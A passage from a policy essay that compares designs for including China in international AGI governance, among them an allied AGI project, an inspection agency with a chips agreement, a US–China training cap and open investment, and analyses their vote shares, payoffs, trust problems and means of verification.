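Votes in the project would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries' shares would carry votes.

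Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds AGI, what rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model, whether to reject a willing applicant, whether a non-member is in good standing, and how to amend the treaty.

If China bought the whole 23 percent and every holder of the reserved shares voted with it, they would have 33 percent, and blocking a decision takes more than 33.3 percent. So even in the best case for China, the founders, with the other 67 percent, could reject its application, declare it out of good standing or rewrite its terms of membership. Its real position would probably be weaker, because others would buy some of the shares. If companies bought 10 points of the 23 and their shares dropped out of the count, the founders would hold 67 votes out of 90, or 74 percent. In the NSG, by contrast, China can block a decision alone.

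The founders' margin above two thirds is so thin that they keep it only if they all agree. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes of just under 2 percent, one dissenter would bring the founders below two thirds. China could then block a decision if it held all the open shares and the holders of the reserved shares voted with it.

In MacAskill's main text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. His draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, if China held 23 percent, it and the United States would together have 75 percent and could pass any major decision over the objections of all the other founders. Japan and South Korea would have good reason to insist on the version in the main text.

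A member with 23 percent of the votes would have a veto only if major decisions required more than 77 percent. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 percent for its most important decisions, so the United States can block them with about 16.5 percent. The founders of an AGI project would be unlikely to let China block the deployment of a model. They might accept a narrower veto over changes to China's own terms and decisions about its good standing, because it would not slow their work. Such a veto would have helped China in the Galileo satellite project, where the European Union changed the arrangements after China had joined.

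### An inspection agency beside an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes separating the regulation of AI from its development. National regulators would check the largest training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common safeguards, monitor compliance and share benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models in a joint project.

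China would be outside most of this. Belfield sees an advantage in having all the main AI powers in one agency, because no country could then undercut the others on safety. But he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, given the general hostility, China's objections to chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. He calls joint development by the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". The chips agreement is more open to China. Belfield points out that current controls simply cut China off, while the agreement would at least allow restrictions to be loosened if China's assurances could be verified.

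The founders could go further than Belfield expects and open the agency and the chips agreement to China while keeping the joint project closed. This design is the closest to the NSG. China would keep its own programme, help write the standards, accept inspection and gain the chips it lacks. The agency's safeguards could also cover the allied project, so both sides would follow the same safety and security rules. Those rules would not cap the size of anyone's training runs, however, so the allied lead could keep growing.

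The members' main objection would be that chips strengthen China's programme. Belfield describes a type of chip that might ease this concern. Frontier training needs very many chips that exchange data quickly, so a chip with a built-in limit on its connections to other chips is much less useful for training but can still run a finished model. Members could sell such chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones. This compromise is less safe than it was in 2024, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and a country that can run many copies of a good model can use them to design the next one.

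Members of a chips agreement would also need China less than the nuclear suppliers did. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the industrial goods the NSG controls, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies, all in the United States and allied countries, so no outside exporter could fill the orders members refused. This would change if Chinese companies began to sell good AI chips abroad in quantity. Members would then want China inside for the same reason the nuclear suppliers did, and China could ask for a better position in the agreement. In 2024 Belfield thought an independent Chinese supply was years if not decades away.

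He also argues that an allied project would alarm Beijing less than an American one. A leader planning a surprise attack would find it hard to bring allies and companies along in secret. The project would also have to share risk assessments and test results among its members, and it could pass redacted versions to rivals. He therefore ranks an allied project as the most peaceful of three options, ahead of private companies and a purely American programme, though also the least feasible. But he expects Washington to make the decisions and merely notify or consult its partners. Allies could then object or leave, which might restrain the United States less than the votes MacAskill's design would give them.

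### A limit that binds everyone

In the earlier example, the rival would refuse a second-tier place that required only the rival to stop. If the members stop as well, the rival still gives up its programme, worth 7, but it gains access worth 3 and avoids the loss of 6 that the members' lead would have caused. It ends up 2 better off, so it accepts. The members give up a lead worth 6, so they accept only if a slower race is worth more than 6 to them. That value includes a lower risk of disaster, the money they save, and the end of the rival's programme.

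The members could also give up only part of their lead.

| Share of the lead the members give up | Rival's gain or loss | What a slower race must be worth to the members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 7 = −4 | Nothing |
| Half | 3 − 7 + 3 = −1 | More than 3 |
| Two thirds | 3 − 7 + 4 = 0 | More than 4 |
| All | 3 − 7 + 6 = +2 | More than 6 |

With these numbers, the rival joins only if the members give up more than two thirds of their lead. A token slowdown would shrink that lead without bringing the rival in. If the rival also fears losing control of AI, it benefits from the slower race itself and would join for a smaller concession.

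Whether the members could value a slower race so highly depends mostly on how dangerous they think the race is. If racing adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, a limit that removes this risk is worth more to them than their lead, valued at 6, as long as they count the catastrophe as a loss of more than 60. If racing adds only one percentage point, the loss would have to be more than 600, or a hundred times the value of the lead. Human extinction would easily exceed either threshold. Governments that reject the limit are therefore more likely to doubt the danger, or to doubt that the limit would remove it, than to think a lead is worth a known risk of extinction.

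Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a limit of this type in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The agreement would depend on the United States and China and would last until developers could build such AI safely, which might take decades.

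Nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of the threshold in the Intelsat proposal and about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023. Training above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have to run continuously for roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape inspection would be little use for a banned training run.

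China would have more say under this design than under any other. The executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Either could veto the technical staff's work. Other countries would have much less say, because amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them. For Japan or Britain, this would be worse than being a founding member of an allied project, though they might prefer it to an uncontrolled race.

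The agreement offers less access. Members could keep AI chips and run existing models, while outsiders would lose their chip supply. But a country could use another's models only with the owner's permission. If access were worth nothing to the rival in the example, its net payoff would be 6 − 7 = −1 and it would refuse to join, so the agreement might have to include chips for permitted uses.

The agreement would also freeze the American lead but not remove it, because the United States could still run its better models on its larger stock of chips. China would gain enough to join only if most of the lead it feared would come from models that nobody has trained yet.

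Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would require the United States to give up its technological lead, and they thought in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. So they suggest starting with easier steps, such as a joint declaration, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these steps, although neither side described it as the start of a halt.

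The agreement does not rule out a later joint project. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the limits could be a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The two sides would then pool their capabilities after a period of restraint, when neither had a fast-growing lead to protect. Supporters of an allied lead propose building that lead first and offering to cooperate with rivals later.

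### Shares in an AGI company

Under a model called open global investment, companies would keep developing AGI, and foreign governments, funds and individuals could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them or force foreign investors to sell their shares. One version would let a rival power hold up to a fifth of the leading company.

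This would require very little of China, which could buy shares and keep its own programme. It could also reduce the incentive to race. In RAND's model, with the earlier values of 10 for coming first and 4 for coming second, a country that speeds up alone adds a quarter of the difference to its expected prize, or 1.5, which is more than the shared cost of 1. Suppose China owns a stake that pays it 2.5 if the American company wins. China then gets 6.5 for coming second instead of 4, and the United States keeps 7.5 for winning instead of 10. The difference between first and second falls from 6 to 3.5 for both countries. Speeding up alone then adds only 0.875, which is less than the shared cost, so both holding back is stable, but so is both racing.

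The stake must be worth more than 2 to have this effect. That is a fifth of the winner's prize, the same share as the suggested limit on foreign ownership. In reality, a fifth of the shares would bring China much less than a fifth of the prize, because shareholders receive profits, while the military power that a government fears most would stay with the host country. Supporters of open investment accept that a stake would not make a rival abandon its programme, but they hope it would make the rival less hurried.

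Shares may also bring little influence. Suppose the company has 100 shares, 99 with one vote each and one with a thousand. A rival with 20 ordinary shares would own a fifth of the company but have less than 2 percent of the votes. The company could distribute votes more equally, but the American government already screens Chinese investment in sensitive technology and would be unlikely to give Beijing real influence over the leading AI developer.

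The model's main attraction is that well-tested law protects ownership, but governments can suspend that protection in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have to expect its stake to be frozen too in a conflict over Taiwan, just when it would most need influence over the company.

### The designs compared

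| Design | Voice for China | Access for China | Limits on members | Durability | Acceptance by members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Votes without a veto | Some model use, and chips if it joins | National programmes stop, the joint one grows | Founders can change the terms | Most likely |
| Agency and chips agreement, opened to China | A part in writing standards | Advanced or limited chips | Same safety rules, no cap on size | Members can stop deliveries | Doubtful, because chips help China's programme |
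| US–China limit on training | A veto | Chips for permitted uses | Yes | Either power can leave | Only if they greatly fear the race |
| Open investment | Few votes | Profits and products | None | The host can freeze shares | Doubtful for a large Chinese stake |

The designs that would suit China best are the hardest for the members to accept, because most of what would attract China, such as a veto, chips or an end to the members' lead, would require the members to give something up. Both sides will make concessions only if there is a danger they both want to avoid. Without one, the founders are likely to choose something close to MacAskill's plan, and China is likely to refuse it.

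The agency and the limit on training could be combined in a smaller bargain. China would accept inspection and a common cap on the largest training runs. In return, it would get a veto over changes to the cap and a supply of chips with limited connections. It could keep its programme under the cap, as nuclear-armed NSG members keep their weapons. The allies could also run a joint project under the cap, though the cap would make the project less valuable to them.

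### Why China would doubt the promise

A rival has little reason to accept even a generous offer if the members can take it back. In the example where everyone stops, the rival gives up 7 for benefits worth 9, of which 3 comes from access and 6 from the end of the members' lead. If the members broke their word after the rival had closed its programme, the rival would lose the 7 and get nothing. It should therefore accept only if it thinks the members are more than 7/9 (about 78 percent) likely to keep their promise. The American and Chinese governments have rarely trusted each other that much on military questions.

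The threshold falls if the rival can rebuild part of its programme after the members break the agreement. If rebuilding recovered 4 of the 7 it would otherwise lose, it would lose only 3 if the members cheated and still gain 2 if they did not. A 60 percent chance that they would keep their word would then be enough. But a rival that could rebuild quickly could also use that ability to cheat, so the members would have more reason to doubt its promise.

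Brazil's experience in the Missile Technology Control Regime shows that a member can be disappointed even when nobody breaks a written promise. Brazil joined in 1995 hoping for space technology but, as Zaborsky describes, got American pressure on its rocket programme instead. The partners had never agreed to supply technology. In 2000 Brazil signed an agreement with the United States to let American satellites fly from its launch site at Alcântara. The agreement barred Brazil from spending the income on rockets of the size that the regime restricts most, a category that would have included its own satellite launcher. Brazil's congress never approved it, and the two countries agreed on new terms only in 2019.

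An AGI consortium could avoid Brazil's problem by writing down exactly what a new member would receive. China would want to know which models it could use, how soon after the founders, how much computing power came with them, and who would decide that it had broken the rules. MacAskill's draft promises non-members in good standing the use of models that the project has "chosen to make open-access". The project could keep this promise by opening only old or weak models, which would give China almost nothing.

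Even precise terms do not protect a user who depends on someone else's machines. Foreign users reportedly lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the reports are accurate, the cutoff affected customers in general and was not aimed at a rival power that had signed an agreement. But Anthropic does not publish its weights, so a customer who loses access has no copy to fall back on. A Chinese ministry or company that relied on the consortium's model would be in the same position. A promise of access would therefore be easier to believe if China kept models it could run itself.

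American politics adds to the doubt, because a president can reverse a predecessor's policy and a new Congress can block money or licences. The United States and China signed a nuclear agreement in July 1985, but the certifications that allowed American companies to use it took more than 12 years. Beijing would want commitments that do not depend on who holds office.

### Exchanging in stages

The two sides could divide the bargain into small steps so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once. If they split the example into four equal steps, the rival would give up 1.75 at a time and receive 2.25 in return. If the members failed to deliver at one step, the rival could stop, having lost 1.75 instead of 7. The Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy failed partly because each side wanted the other to take the large, risky step first.

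Staging protects the rival only if it keeps what it received earlier. It would keep the chips delivered and the knowledge its engineers gained, but members can end access to a model at any time and resume training they had stopped. A rival that had closed three quarters of its programme in return for access and restraint could lose the benefits of all the earlier steps in one day. The exchange should therefore include some goods that members cannot take back, though these are also the goods they least want to hand over.

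The value of AI may also arrive unevenly. If the final step before AGI matters far more than all the earlier ones, each side has a strong reason to cooperate until that step and then cheat. Cooperating in small steps works better for a long, gradual slowdown than for a race that both sides expect to end in a year or two.

Scher and colleagues try to deter cheating at the end with strict rules for leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. Other members could sabotage or even bomb its facilities if it then pursued superintelligence. A small state might take this seriously, but only China could enforce the rule against the United States, and only the United States could enforce it against China, at the risk of war. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation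 Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, and it is far weaker than the United States or China.

### Sharing custody

Members can also make a promise harder to break by giving others physical control over something valuable. In MacAskill's design, the founders would encrypt the model's weights and each hold part of the key, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. Data centres would be spread across the founding countries, half of them in the United States, and the leaders of every founder could shut them down. These measures would stop the United States from taking over the project. They would do nothing for China, which would hold no part of the key and have no power to shut down the data centres.

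If China became a tenth key-holder, the nine founders could still unlock the weights without it, since two thirds of ten means seven. China would be protected only if its part of the key were always required, and then it could stop the project whenever it liked. The encryption also protects the weights only in storage. A model has to be decrypted to run, so whoever controls the building might still copy it unless the chips kept it secret. Forethought proposes the scheme only if it proves technically feasible.

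Scher and colleagues mention three stronger arrangements that their draft does not include. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. Every new AI chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or both countries could keep their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.

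Each arrangement creates a new danger. A switch that can destroy an enemy's AI would be a tempting target in the first hours of a war, and hackers might find it before then. Chips that need approval would stop more gradually, so they would be less useful for a surprise attack. But American companies design most of the best chips, and China would suspect a hidden way around the lock. A third country would need enough independence to resist pressure from both powers. Singapore might not look neutral to China, because it is a founder of Pax Silica and still needs American licences for advanced chips.

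China already has one guarantee against losing access to an allied model, because the members need the minerals it refines and it could cut off their supply in return. This might make Beijing more willing to rely on the model, as long as the members still depended on Chinese minerals. Pax Silica aims to end that dependence. If the members succeed, they will be safer from Chinese pressure, but China will have less reason to believe their promises. Founders who want China to join might therefore do better to keep some of that dependence.

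### Checking compliance

Every version of the bargain depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. The largest training sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. Extrapolating from past growth, Belfield expected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. He suggested that inspectors could check some activity remotely by sending chips coded challenges that a busy chip could not answer in time. Inspectors could also check a chip's rough location by timing its reply, because a signal takes longer to return from farther away.

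These methods work best on chips made for the purpose. China's own factories would not have to add the features, and neither side could check old chips this way. An agreement would therefore need lists of existing chips and visits to places governments prefer to keep secret. In the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations, which would probably matter more than the formal visits.

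Better methods also weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years, or 243 times fewer. A fixed limit would then allow much more capable models, and small hidden clusters would become dangerous.

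For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But a new training method can be a short piece of code that satellites can't detect, and inspectors could not interview AI systems that do research as they would people. Such a regime would be far more intrusive than what China accepted when it joined the NSG, and the United States would have to accept the same intrusion.
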